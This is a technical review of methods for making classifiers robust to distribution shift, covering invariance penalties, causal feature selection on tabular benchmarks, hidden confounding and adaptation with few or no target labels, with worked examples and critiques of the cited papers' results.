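Ignoring the background lowers ID accuracy by eight points, although the example satisfies every assumption about X*. If all the images were clear, no ID accuracy would be lost, as in the rain example when pressure determines the rain exactly. Makar and colleagues say they focus on settings where a robust predictor could also be optimal in distribution. Their method can remove the trade-off in such settings, but with blurred images it can only provide protection by lowering ID accuracy.

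They also prove that if the MMD on the uncorrelated distribution is at most τ, the risk after a shift to any correlation in the set is less than the risk without correlation plus 2τ. The proof requires the representation to determine the label exactly, a condition the blurred images would violate.

The features X* do not always exist in a usable form. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, consider the assumption plausible for pneumonia in chest X-rays, because the disease looks much the same in men and women. They contrast this with heart conditions, which look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults. In that case, penalising everything that age influences could remove part of the evidence for the heart condition.

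### Why the penalty can save data

With unlimited data, reweighting alone would remove the dependence on the background. In a finite sample, it makes the estimates noisy because a few images get much larger weights than the rest. By a standard approximation, the 1,000 weighted images above are as informative as about 360 images from the uncorrelated distribution.

The penalty compensates by ruling out classifiers that use the background, which leaves fewer ways to fit the training data by chance. For linear classifiers, Makar and colleagues compare bounds on the complexity of the permitted set, which limits how far training loss can differ from true loss:

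limit on the weights only: A√(B₁² + B₂²) / √n

with the MMD penalty: (A B₁ + τB₂/D) / √n

Here n is the number of examples and A is the maximum size of the weights. D is the distance between the average water image and the average land image. B₂ is the maximum size of an image's component along the direction between those two averages, and B₁ is the maximum size of the rest.

If τ is 0 and B₂ is three times B₁, the penalty divides the bound by √10, so a tenth as many examples give the same bound. If B₁ is three times B₂, the penalty saves only 10 per cent of the examples. It therefore helps most when the shortcut dominates the image, as a background does. The penalty does not exclude the best invariant predictor, so this gain involves no loss of accuracy on the uncorrelated distribution. However, both formulas are upper bounds, and the actual errors may differ by less than the bounds do.

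The first Waterbirds experiment is consistent with this account. When Makar and colleagues trained on images in which bird type and background were uncorrelated, the penalised networks did better than the others both on similar images and after a shift. These images used only a few hundred backgrounds, all clearly water or land. With the full set of backgrounds, which included land and water pictures that were hard to tell apart, no method was clearly better.

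### Results on birds and chest X-rays

When the training correlation was 90 per cent, the network with both weights and an MMD penalty did best on Waterbirds, and its lead was largest when the test correlation was far from 90 per cent. Among the networks without the penalty, the weighted one did best. The network with the penalty but no weights was fairly robust but performed poorly, as expected from the 60 per cent limit.

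In a second experiment, Makar and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection, with sex as the shortcut. They left out most of the healthy women, so that 90 per cent of the remaining women had pneumonia and 90 per cent of the men did not. In the shifted test, half of each sex had pneumonia. The results are AUROCs, the probability that a network scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random healthy one. The last row is calculated from these proportions.

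| Method | No shift | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Weights and MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| MMD penalty without weights in training | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| MMD penalty within each class | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Risk extrapolation | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Ranking every woman above every man | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Adding the penalty to the weights raised the score under the shift by 0.06 and lowered it without a shift by 0.01, which is within the sampling error. This is weak evidence that robustness can be gained with almost no loss of performance, because the ordinary network is a poor standard of comparison. Its score of 0.71 is well below the 0.86 that sex alone would give, so it had not fully learned the shortcut.

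The penalised network still used sex. Under the assumed graph, a network that ignored sex would have the same AUROC in both tests, because the proportion of women would not affect its scores among patients with pneumonia or among healthy ones. The drop from 0.85 to 0.75 therefore suggests that some of its ID performance came from the shortcut. Makar and colleagues acknowledge that some dependence on the shortcut also remained in the Waterbirds results.

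By a rough calculation assuming normally distributed scores, a network that combined sex with separate evidence from the lungs, which alone would score 0.75, could reach about 0.92 without a shift. Ignoring sex would lower the ID score by 0.17. The experiment supports using the penalty together with weights, but it does not show that a network can give up this shortcut without lowering its ID score.

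### Why the right penalty depends on causal direction

A penalty can compare the two backgrounds across all images, or separately among waterbirds and among landbirds. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call these the marginal and the conditional penalty. They derive both from a property called counterfactual invariance, which means that changing the shortcut while leaving all else fixed would not change the prediction:

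f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′ of the shortcut

No dataset contains the same natural example with both values of the shortcut, so Veitch and colleagues derive how an invariant predictor would behave on ordinary data. In Waterbirds, its outputs for waterbirds would have the same distribution on either background. Its outputs overall would still differ between backgrounds, because more of the birds on water are waterbirds. Only the marginal penalty therefore needs weights.

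The conditional penalty can be hard to estimate. If a training step uses 16 images and a tenth of them show waterbirds, only about two waterbird images are available for comparing backgrounds. Makar and colleagues suggest that this explains the penalty's weaker results in their tests.

The choice of penalty reverses if the input causes the target. Suppose a network predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will vote it helpful, and the engineer wants it to ignore tone. Half the reviews are detailed and, independently, half are about books. Readers vote for every review that is detailed or about a book. Book reviews are always positive in tone, and the others are always negative. Detail is then equally common in positive and negative reviews, so a predictor based on detail satisfies the marginal penalty. Among helpful reviews, however, half of the positive ones and all of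 the negative ones are detailed, so the conditional penalty would discourage the network from using detail, even though detail makes reviews helpful.

The choice of penalty can also depend on how the correlation arose. In the causal direction, the marginal penalty suits a correlation that comes from a common cause, such as product type. If the correlation comes only from which reviews entered the dataset, and the shortcut adds no useful information of its own, the conditional penalty is again suitable.

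Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT, a language model, using Amazon reviews. In one anti-causal task, they made the words "the" and "a" carry an artificial shortcut. Changing the shortcut altered as few as 1.4 per cent of predicted labels with the conditional penalty and as few as 2.8 per cent with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also reduced accuracy. In a task with natural reviews, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to swaps between positive and negative adjectives.

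The matching penalty improved performance under shifts but somewhat lowered ID accuracy, a drop that Veitch and colleagues attribute to the loss of the shortcut. They found a similar trade-off in a task where a network decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "not" are the shortcut. The conditional penalty slightly lowered overall accuracy but greatly raised worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut that the network handles worst. When the penalty was too strong, the network gave every pair of sentences the same label, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

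Even the matching penalty can remove too much. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that ignores everything enthusiasm influences loses this information, even if it is useful in every environment. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor does not, in general, have the lowest worst-case risk. It does under further conditions, mainly that the parts of the input influenced by the shortcut add no information about the label beyond the rest of the input.

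### What happens with the wrong constraint

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no single independence constraint suits every relation between shortcut and label. In their method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), the user specifies how each labelled attribute is related to the target, and this determines the penalty. CACM uses a conditional penalty for an attribute that the label influences and a marginal penalty for one that shares a hidden cause with the label.

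They compared constraints using small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys in which they had linked the lighting to the toy's category. The table gives accuracy in a new environment.

| What the network must not learn from lighting | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| No constraint (ordinary training) | 65.5% |
| Independence across all images | 72.7% |
| Independence within each environment | 76.2% |
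| Independence within each category | 79.7% |
| Independence within each category and environment | 85.4% |

The environments contained different toys, so a comparison that ignored the environment would penalise real differences between toys as well as differences in lighting. On coloured digits, where all environments drew their digits from the same distribution, accounting for the environment raised accuracy only from 69.7 to 70.4 per cent.

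Every constraint in the table beat ordinary training, even the least suitable one, so knowing which attribute to penalise was useful by itself. Using the causal graph to choose the constraint added as much as 13 points more. But these results depend on a well-chosen penalty strength. Kaur and colleagues found that accuracy dropped below 40 per cent when they made a wrong constraint too strong, while the correct one was much less sensitive to the strength. They chose the strength with validation data that resembled the test environment, so a wrong constraint would be riskier for an engineer without such data.

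Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for methods that use environments but not shortcut labels. They prove that their definition of a shift with an invariant part allows only three families of causal structure. In one, the inputs include both causes and effects of the target, and the invariant part consists of the target's causal parents. IRM is meant for this case, but Waterbirds belongs to the anti-causal family.

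### Pairs that differ only in the shortcut

An engineer who can change the shortcut in an image can penalise its effect directly:

loss = classification loss + λ × average of (f(x) − f(x′))²

where x and x′ show the same bird on different backgrounds. Suppose a linear predictor has weight a on the bird and b on the background, and the background values in each pair differ by 2. The penalty is then λ(2b)² = 4λb². It shrinks only the weight on the background, as the risk difference did with the umbrellas. The correlation between bird and background does not affect this, so the penalty needs no weights.

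Pairs also avoid a weakness of the MMD approach. Two groups of images can have the same distribution of predictions even if changing the background would alter individual predictions, as long as those changes cancel out. Matching distributions are therefore necessary for counterfactual invariance but do not guarantee it.

Because real photographs rarely come in exact pairs, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's conditional variance penalty instead uses groups of photographs known to show the same person or object with the same label. It penalises the variance of the predictions within each group, which discourages the network from using features that vary between photographs in the same group.

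Editing images artificially can also produce pairs, provided the edits don't change the evidence for the label. Wang and Veitch give the example of retinal photographs, where an edit may change the lighting but not the number of damaged blood vessels. The edits must also change the shortcut. In Makar and colleagues' Waterbirds tests, random flips and rotations gave less protection than the weighted penalty, as expected, because they don't remove a water background.

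Edits are easier in text than in images. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite only the words that express the shortcut, such as the names and pronouns in a biography when the task is to predict the person's occupation. Sex can't be edited as simply in a chest X-ray, so an engineer would have to rely on labels or on a generative model whose edits may be wrong.

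Even perfect pairs do not remove the fundamental trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In the blurred Waterbirds images, they would teach the network to ignore the background, and its in-distribution accuracy would still fall from 98 to 90 per cent.

### Methods that use only the group labels

The labels for bird and background divide the images into four groups. If a shift changes only how often each background occurs with each bird, the error rate within each group stays the same. Makar and D'Amour use this to write the risk under any correlation as

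R = sum over labels y of P(y) × [P(V = 0 | y) R₀y + P(V = 1 | y) R₁y]

where R₀y and R₁y are the risks on the two backgrounds for label y. If these are equal for each label, changing the correlation has no effect. The formula also lets an engineer calculate the worst case for any classifier, however it was trained.

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common. An ordinary network misclassifies 2 per cent of waterbirds on water and 20 per cent of waterbirds on land, along with 1 per cent of landbirds on land and 10 per cent of landbirds on water. A second network misclassifies 5 per cent of every group.

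| Accuracy | Ordinary network | Equal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 90% of each bird on its usual background | 97.2% | 95% |
| Average, every bird on its unusual background | 85% | 95% |
| Worst group | 80% | 95% |

Several methods aim for the second network without an MMD penalty. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest of the four group losses. Balanced sampling draws equally from the groups. When the two classes are equally common and so are the two backgrounds, it has the same expected effect as Makar and colleagues' weights. Last-layer retraining keeps the features of an ordinary network and refits only its last layer on balanced data. This takes little compute, but it works only if the features already describe the bird well.

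The network that Makar and colleagues trained with weights but no penalty is their closest comparison to balanced sampling. On the X-rays, it matched the full method when there was no shift and scored 0.06 lower under the shift. With unlimited data, adding the penalty to the weights would not change the resulting predictor, so the penalty's advantage in this setting comes from making better use of limited data.

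Kaur and colleagues included group DRO in their Waterbirds tests. In a second version of the tests, they added weather effects to half of the training images and all of the test images.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, original | Worst-group accuracy, with weather |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 37.0% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 37.7% |
| Group DRO | 70.4% | 53.1% |
| Conditional MMD penalty | 77.0% | 52.3% |
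| CACM | 84.5% | 70.5% |

CACM leads by a wide margin, but part of the lead may come from better information. It received labels for the background, while the other methods in this comparison seem to have received only the environment. Kaur and colleagues gave other methods similar labels in separate tests, but the 14-point gap between CACM and group DRO here is weak evidence that a causal penalty beats group DRO when both have the same labels. This comparison also omits average accuracy, so it doesn't show how much accuracy CACM loses on images like those in training.

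The causal graph helps an engineer decide which penalty is compatible with accurate prediction and which shifts leave the group errors unchanged. Group DRO and balanced sampling don't need the graph during training, but anyone who uses their group errors to predict performance elsewhere is still assuming that the shift leaves those errors unchanged. If a new hospital's scanner makes pneumonia harder to see in everyone, all four group errors can rise, even if they were equal in training. Balancing the scans by sex also wouldn't help if the network had learned to rely on the metal token instead.

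## Causal features against all features on sixteen tabular tasks

In a table of data about people, each column has a meaning, such as age or education, so a researcher can look up which columns influence the target and train a model only on those. This steers the model towards causes without a regularisation penalty. Nastl and Hardt did this for 16 prediction tasks in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). On every task, models trained on all the columns predicted at least as well in a new environment as models trained only on the causal ones.

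### The tasks and the sorting of features

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and each requires a yes-or-no prediction. Fourteen come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tabular data. Each task holds out some environments from training as the OOD test. The last four columns of this table give the number of features in each set.

| Task | OOD test | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
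|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Diabetes | Racial groups other than white | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Voting in a presidential election | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Death of an intensive-care patient | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features with help from published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the target and the reverse is hard to argue for. The arguably causal set contains the causal features plus those whose influence on the target is plausible but uncertain, or runs both ways. An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the target.

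For diabetes, the causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity is only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also add weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

The strict set leaves out many probable causes. For death in intensive care, it contains only age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, and nothing about the patient's illness.

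### Comparing the sets on both distributions

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network and various methods designed for robustness. They tried 50 settings per method and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out ID data. The main comparison involved training about 42,000 models.

They then plotted ID accuracy against OOD accuracy. One model dominates another if it is at least as accurate on both distributions and more accurate on one. For example, among models scoring (80, 70), (78, 72) and (77, 71), the second dominates the third, but neither of the first two dominates the other. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier, which shows the best available combinations of the two accuracies.

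On all 16 tasks, the frontier for all features dominated the frontiers for both causal sets, allowing for sampling error. The frontier for the arguably causal set dominated the frontier for the strict one.

The size of the advantage varied widely. In the diabetes plot, every feature set has an accuracy of roughly 87 to 88 per cent ID and 82.5 to 83.5 per cent OOD, and a predictor that gives everyone the more common answer does almost as well as the best model. In the income plot, OOD accuracy ranges from about 60 to about 80 per cent.

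In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the comparison. They averaged over five random settings per method instead of tuning. The table gives their averages over several of the tasks, with ID accuracy before OOD accuracy.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 81.2% / 69.9% | 84.8% / 76.7% | 85.2% / 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 80.5% / 69.7% | 81.9% / 73.8% | 83.6% / 73.3% |
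| IRM | 67.9% / 61.2% | 68.2% / 63.0% | 71.2% / 64.9% |
| V-REx | 54.4% / 56.6% | 62.3% / 63.5% | 59.7% / 63.1% |

For boosted trees, using all features instead of only the causal ones raised OOD accuracy by 7.1 points. Adding just the arguably causal features raised it by 6.8 points, so most of the gain came from features that may well be causes. The network and V-REx did slightly better OOD without the remaining features. The evidence for ranking all features above the causal and arguably causal features combined is therefore weaker than the evidence that the causal features alone do worse than either larger set.

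Nastl and Hardt also compared the drop from ID to OOD accuracy, because a causal predictor might be steadier even if it is less accurate. On seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features. Causal features had the smaller drop only when predicting death in intensive care, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome.

Such a model can lose accuracy without relying on any shortcut. In tuned tests by Reddy and colleagues, IRM scored 67.9 per cent ID and 60.2 per cent OOD on the income task in all five repetitions, which suggests that it gave everyone the same answer. The 7.7-point drop would then mean only that high incomes are more common in New England. An ordinary network scored 82.9 and 81.5 per cent, so it lost less accuracy even though it used the features.

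### How useless-looking effects improved predictions

Five tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better in-distribution than always guessing the more common class, and on two tasks they did extremely badly out-of-distribution. Yet adding them to the causal features improved out-of-distribution accuracy on all five tasks.

This can happen because accuracy changes only when a predicted probability crosses 50 per cent. Suppose 10 per cent of people have diabetes, so the odds are 1 to 9. If high blood pressure is three times as common among people with diabetes as among people without it, it raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. If obesity is four times as common, it raises the probability to 31 per cent. Neither fact alone changes the prediction. But if the two are independent within each group, someone with both has odds of 12 to 9, a probability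 of 57 per cent.

The same arithmetic helps explain why models using only the strict causal features did little more than predict the more common answer on seven tasks. Nastl and Hardt also measured balanced accuracy, which weights both answers equally, however common each is, and their findings held.

### Invariance penalties and searches for causes

Eight tasks had enough training environments for IRM, REx and three other causal methods. None of these methods improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features, and most scored between those models and ordinary models trained on the strict set. Nastl and Hardt suggest the methods may have found features similar to the hand-selected ones, or may have predicted poorly. IRM's constant scores on the income task fit the poor-prediction explanation. Choosing settings by ID accuracy also favours weak penalties, as it did on Colored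 MNIST, so the tests do not show what a better selection rule would achieve.

Nastl and Hardt also tried algorithms that search for causes, but every set of features the algorithms found did worse than the arguably causal features. The algorithms were invariant causal prediction and two older methods, PC and FCI, which infer a causal graph by testing which variables remain related when others are held fixed. Invariant causal prediction found direct causes on one of six tasks, PC on four of 14 and FCI on one of 14. For unemployment, PC selected occupation and the number of weeks worked in the past year, although weeks worked is more plausibly a result of unemployment.

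### Checks for misclassified features

Nobody knows the true causal graph for these tasks, so some features are probably in the wrong set. Nastl and Hardt removed each causal feature in turn, then added each missing feature in turn to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets of the features for most tasks. With one exception, no altered causal set or random subset clearly outperformed the full feature set out of distribution.

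The exception was ASSISTments, where the model predicts whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool, and the environments are schools. OOD accuracy rose when the model was trained without the feature recording which skill the question tested (rounding, for example), even though the skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer. The mix of skills differs greatly between schools, so the training data may have contained too few examples of some skills, a problem that can affect causal features too.

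The checks make it unlikely that one misplaced feature explains the results, but they are less informative about several errors at once. For diabetes, if each feature has an even chance of entering a random subset, only about eight of 500 subsets would exclude all six anti-causal features, and those eight would also lack about half the causes.

### Mild shifts and missing causes

The results do not refute the causal predictor's worst-case guarantee, which covers shifts of any size and assumes that the data include every direct cause. One or both of these conditions may not apply to these tasks.

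If the shifts are mild, a model using all features can outperform one using only causal features, even when the causal set is complete and correct, as in the rain example. Nastl and Hardt found the same in simulations, where causal features did better only when the shift was strong and confined to the target's effects.

They also observe that if all environments are positive reweightings of one another, the classifier with the fewest errors in one has the fewest in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, so that people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome everywhere. It can fail if the weights also depend on the outcome. For example, changing how often each bird appears on each background is a reweighting, and it made the background of the blurred Waterbirds images hinder classification instead of helping it.

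Features that are not causes can also help prediction by standing in for a missing cause. Suppose rain depends on humidity H as well as pressure, so that Y = X1 + H + N, but the forecaster has no humidity readings. Condensation on windows, W = H + L, neither causes rain nor results from it. H and all the noises have variance 1. Average humidity is 0 in the training town and 2 in a new town.

| Inputs | Risk in the training town | Risk in the new town |
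|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 2 | 6 |
| Pressure and condensation (weights 1 and 0.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Pressure and humidity | 1 | 1 |

Pressure is the only measured cause, but adding condensation as a feature lowers both ID and OOD risk and shrinks the increase in risk between towns from 4 to 1. There is no trade-off between ID and OOD performance here because condensation is a proxy for an unmeasured cause whose distribution has changed. But condensation would mislead the forecaster in a town with better-insulated windows.

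### The theory of hidden confounding

Reddy and colleagues attribute Nastl and Hardt's results to this kind of stand-in. Their theory concerns a hidden confounder, a variable that influences both the inputs and the target. In the food stamps task, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives the benefit.

Their simulation shows that a confounder can make a model learn the reverse of the true relation. For example, if one environment contains the points (1, 11) and (2, 12) and another contains (6, 6) and (7, 7), the target rises with the input within each environment but falls across the pooled data. In data of this kind, ordinary regression, IRM, V-REx and group DRO all learned the falling relation. Adding summaries of each environment's inputs, such as their average and spread, recovered the rising one. Adding a proxy for the confounder improved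 predictions further.

The theory measures information in bits. Mutual information, I(A; B), is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If φ is a model's representation of the inputs, Ŷ its prediction and E the environment, then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

The first term on the right is the information the representation contains about the target within an environment. The second measures how much the target's distribution differs between environments. The third, called concept shift, measures how much the target still depends on the environment once we know the representation. The last term is information that the prediction does not use.

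Reddy and colleagues claim that under hidden confounding the second and third terms cancel, so a model should learn the relation specific to each environment. Their proof does not establish this in general. It combines two inequalities. One implies that I(Y; E | φ) − I(Y; E) is at least zero, and the other implies that it is at most zero. Both can hold only if the difference is zero, which is what the proof was meant to show.

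Their result on proxies is more useful. A proxy that adds information about the target within environments must increase the first term. They also argue that such a proxy reduces concept shift, as condensation does in the rain example, but this argument relies on what "usually" happens when we condition on another variable.

The evidence from real data is weak. Reddy and colleagues estimated the shifts in eight of the tasks and took them as a sign of hidden confounding, but a change in the target's own equation could produce the same shifts. For seven of the tasks, the estimated concept shift is between 1.88 and 2.13, which cannot be correct because a yes-or-no target contains at most one bit of information. The confounders are also unobserved, and the list of candidates came from GPT-4o, a language model.

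### Which explanations the data can separate

The strict set clearly loses accuracy because it is missing causes. Five facts about age, sex, ethnicity and body size cannot describe why a patient is in intensive care, and the averages from Reddy and colleagues show how much accuracy improves when the arguably causal features are added. Comparing the strict set with all features is therefore a poor test of what a complete set of causes could achieve.

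The small remaining advantage of all features is harder to explain, because mild shifts and stand-ins would both produce it. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to strengthen the shift in the non-causal features while holding everything else fixed, which existing surveys and hospital records do not allow.

Researchers can use labelled OOD data for a partial check by comparing people who have the same causal features but live in different environments. If the outcome were equally common among them in every environment, there would be no sign of a shifting missing cause, and mild shifts would be the simpler explanation. If its frequency differed, either a missing cause had shifted or the target's own equation had changed. Nastl and Hardt give an example that either could explain, in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California.

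They also name a task where causal reasoning may be more useful. In hospital records, asthma appears to lower the risk of dying from pneumonia, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. A model that used this relation to decide who could safely stay at home would deprive those patients of the care that had protected them. The 16 tasks compare existing groups of people and do not test a model after a change in treatment. Their results are therefore good evidence about moving a model to another region or group, but much weaker evidence about changing how people are treated.

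### When a few labelled cases are enough

So far, the engineer has had to choose a predictor without any data from the new environment. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study what changes when the engineer has a few labelled cases from that environment.

They consider linear regression with many examples from a source environment and n examples from the target environment, where the model will be used. Causal knowledge supplies a list of K feature sets that may be invariant. The learner fits one candidate predictor per set on the source data, then uses the target data to choose or combine them. A candidate's margin is

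Δ = its risk in the target environment − the best candidate's risk there

Causal knowledge helps if every other candidate has a margin of at least about log(K)/n, the source data are plentiful, and the inputs do not differ too much between the environments. If one candidate also matches the best linear predictor for the target environment, the number of target examples needed to come within ε of that predictor's risk can fall from the order of d/ε to the order of d, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs and ε = 0.01, the number would fall from about 2,000 to about 20, ignoring constant factors.

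When the margins are smaller than this, no algorithm can reliably get the benefit, even with two candidates and unlimited source data. Ordinary cross-validation may need larger margins, of about 1/√n, so with 100 examples it may miss differences below about 0.1. The procedure that Kostin and colleagues propose needs a margin of only about 0.01, again ignoring constants and the logarithm.

Their example is a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The source and target populations have different skin tones, which changes how one symptom appears. Nobody knows whether the other symptom changes too. The causes alone are invariant either way. Adding the second symptom keeps the set invariant only if that symptom stays the same, in which case the larger set predicts better. Labels for a few patients from the target population can determine which set to use.

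The rain example has the same structure. A forecaster moving to a new town can use pressure alone, with risk 1, or the mixed predictor, with risk 0.5 + v/4. If nobody interferes with umbrellas there, the mixed predictor's risk is lower by 0.5. By a rough calculation, comparing the two predictors' squared errors on 25 days would then identify the better one about 98 per cent of the time. If v is 10, the mixed predictor's risk is higher by 2, and this soon becomes obvious. If v is 2, the risks are equal, so no amount of data could separate the predictors, but the choice would make no difference.

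The trade-off in earlier sections arose because the same predictor had to be used on both distributions. This forecaster can keep the mixed predictor in the old town and switch to pressure in the new one only if the records there support the change, so protecting against umbrella giveaways doesn't reduce accuracy in the old town.

### Adapting without labels

Labels from a new environment may arrive late or not at all, but unlabelled inputs are often available at once. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, use them to handle a change in the target's own equation, which the causal predictor cannot survive. They look for features x for which the probability of each label has the form

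P(Y = y | x) in environment e = ρ_y(x, ψ_e(x))

The function ρ_y is the same in every environment, so the engineer can learn it from the training data. The function ψ_e may change, but it does not involve the label, so the engineer can estimate it from the new inputs alone.

An effect of the target can provide the stable part. Suppose that at a certain air pressure, people in every town open an average of 80 umbrellas on rainy days and 20 on dry days. In a new town, the average at that pressure is 50. If p is the chance of rain, then 80p + 20(1 − p) = 50, so p is 0.5. The forecaster can estimate the chance of rain at that pressure without any rainfall records from the town, even if pressure and rain are related differently there.

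The method needs an effect that responds to the target in the same way everywhere, so it would fail if a town banned umbrellas. The effect's average must also differ clearly between labels. If the averages were 52 and 48 umbrellas, an error of one umbrella in the new town's average would change the estimated chance of rain by 25 percentage points. Goddard and Xiang report that their classifier consistently beat the standard and invariance-based methods they compared it with, on both simulated data and measurements from the light tunnel.

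Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, instead keep the unstable features and relearn how to use them in the new environment. Reddy and colleagues describe the method as adjusting to the shift with unlabelled data and requiring the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label.

Colored MNIST meets this condition, and arithmetic shows why relearning is possible there. Shape predicts the label correctly 75 per cent of the time in every environment. If colour matches the label in a fraction c of images, the predictions from shape and colour agree in 0.75c + 0.25(1 − c) of them. An engineer can count these agreements without labels. In the test environment the two predictions agree on 30 per cent of images, so c = 0.1. Colour is therefore wrong 90 per cent of the time, and reversing its prediction gives 90 per cent accuracy, compared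 with 75 per cent for shape alone.

If the engineer knows that shape is the stable feature, a classifier that relearns the meaning of colour, unlike a fixed one, can gain accuracy in training without losing it in the test. The advantage may be smaller on real data, since Reddy and colleagues note that ERM remained competitive with the method on Camelyon17. Relearning also requires a batch of new inputs, so a hospital with a new scanner would have to diagnose its first patients with a predictor chosen beforehand.

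## The 2026 argument that causality resolves the trade-off

On real datasets, neither invariance penalties nor hand-picked causes have reliably beaten ordinary training. Binkyte and colleagues nevertheless argue, in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that causal knowledge is the way to resolve the conflict between robustness and accuracy. They call causality "the solution" in the title, but in the text they claim only that causal methods can soften or resolve trade-offs. An earlier version had a more cautious title, *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (2025).

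### Changing the target

Binkyte and colleagues argue that training for accuracy on one distribution rewards a model for using every predictive relation, including shortcuts, while robustness requires it to avoid those that fail on other distributions. In their approach, which they call selective invariance, an engineer uses a correct causal graph to identify the relations that fail, then removes them and keeps the rest.

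So far this matches the rain example. The claim that causality resolves the conflict depends on a further idea, interventional accuracy, which they define as the expected loss after an intervention I on the data-generating process:

E[loss(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from the distribution that I produces

They write that causal reasoning resolves the tension by making this the training target instead of accuracy on the observed data. Changing the target settles which goal to pursue, but it doesn't improve the causal predictor on unshifted data, where its risk in the rain example is still twice that of the mixed predictor.

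The new target doesn't always favour the causal predictor either. The formula gives a predictor's risk under one intervention, so someone has to decide which interventions matter and how to combine the risks. Suppose the interference with the umbrellas could have variance 0, 1 or 4. The mixed predictor's risks are then 0.5, 0.75 and 1.5. Their average of 0.92 is lower than the causal predictor's risk of 1, but the worst of them is higher. Two forecasters who both care about interventional accuracy could therefore choose different predictors if one compares average risk and the other compares worst-case risk.

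Binkyte and colleagues accept that statistical methods may be enough for a single goal and a limited set of changes. They consider causal knowledge necessary once an engineer adds other goals or wants to preserve accuracy. That claim seems too strong when the only goals are robustness and accuracy. For example, Berarducci and colleagues' estimator balances the two without a causal model.

### The hospital readmission simulation

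To illustrate their argument, Binkyte and colleagues simulated a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. In their causal graph, readmission depends directly on age, insurance type, clinical measurements such as laboratory results, and the hospital's policies. Age also affects the laboratory results and insurance type. Each hospital's equipment leaves an artefact in the records, which doesn't affect readmission but is a noisy indicator of which hospital the record came from. Binkyte and colleagues treat it as unfair for age to affect predictions directly or through insurance type, but not through laboratory results.

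In the robustness test, the models train on hospitals 0 and 1 and make predictions for hospital 2. The artefact has an average value of about 0, 1.5 and 3 in the three hospitals, and the policies change too. One caption counts six methods, but the appendix lists and plots these five:

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Uses laboratory results, insurance type and the artefact |
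| Privacy | Adds noise to every input |
| Fairness | Drops age and penalises differences in predictions between age groups |
| Partly causal | Adds examples with altered insurance types and examples from synthetic hospitals 3 to 6 |
| Causal | Uses only laboratory results and the hospital |

The measures of robustness are accuracy and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a readmission, 0 otherwise). For a patient who isn't readmitted, a prediction of 90 per cent gives a squared difference of 0.81, while a prediction of 50 per cent gives 0.25. The Brier score therefore penalises confident mistakes more heavily, and these can become common in a new hospital even when a model still ranks the patients well.

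The paper plots the results as bar charts, averaged over five random seeds, and gives no table of numbers. The causal model was the most accurate on data like the training data, and also led on fairness, privacy and explainability. The partly causal method was the most robust in hospital 2, so there was still a trade-off between accuracy and robustness when choosing between these two methods. As a side effect, the fairness penalty reduced the model's use of insurance type and laboratory results and made its predictions depend more on the artefact.

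The causal model was more accurate than the others even though it doesn't use age or insurance type, which are direct causes of readmission in this graph. Removing informative inputs can't improve the best possible accuracy. The lead may instead come from the hospital input, which only the causal model received, while the others had to infer the hospital from the artefact.

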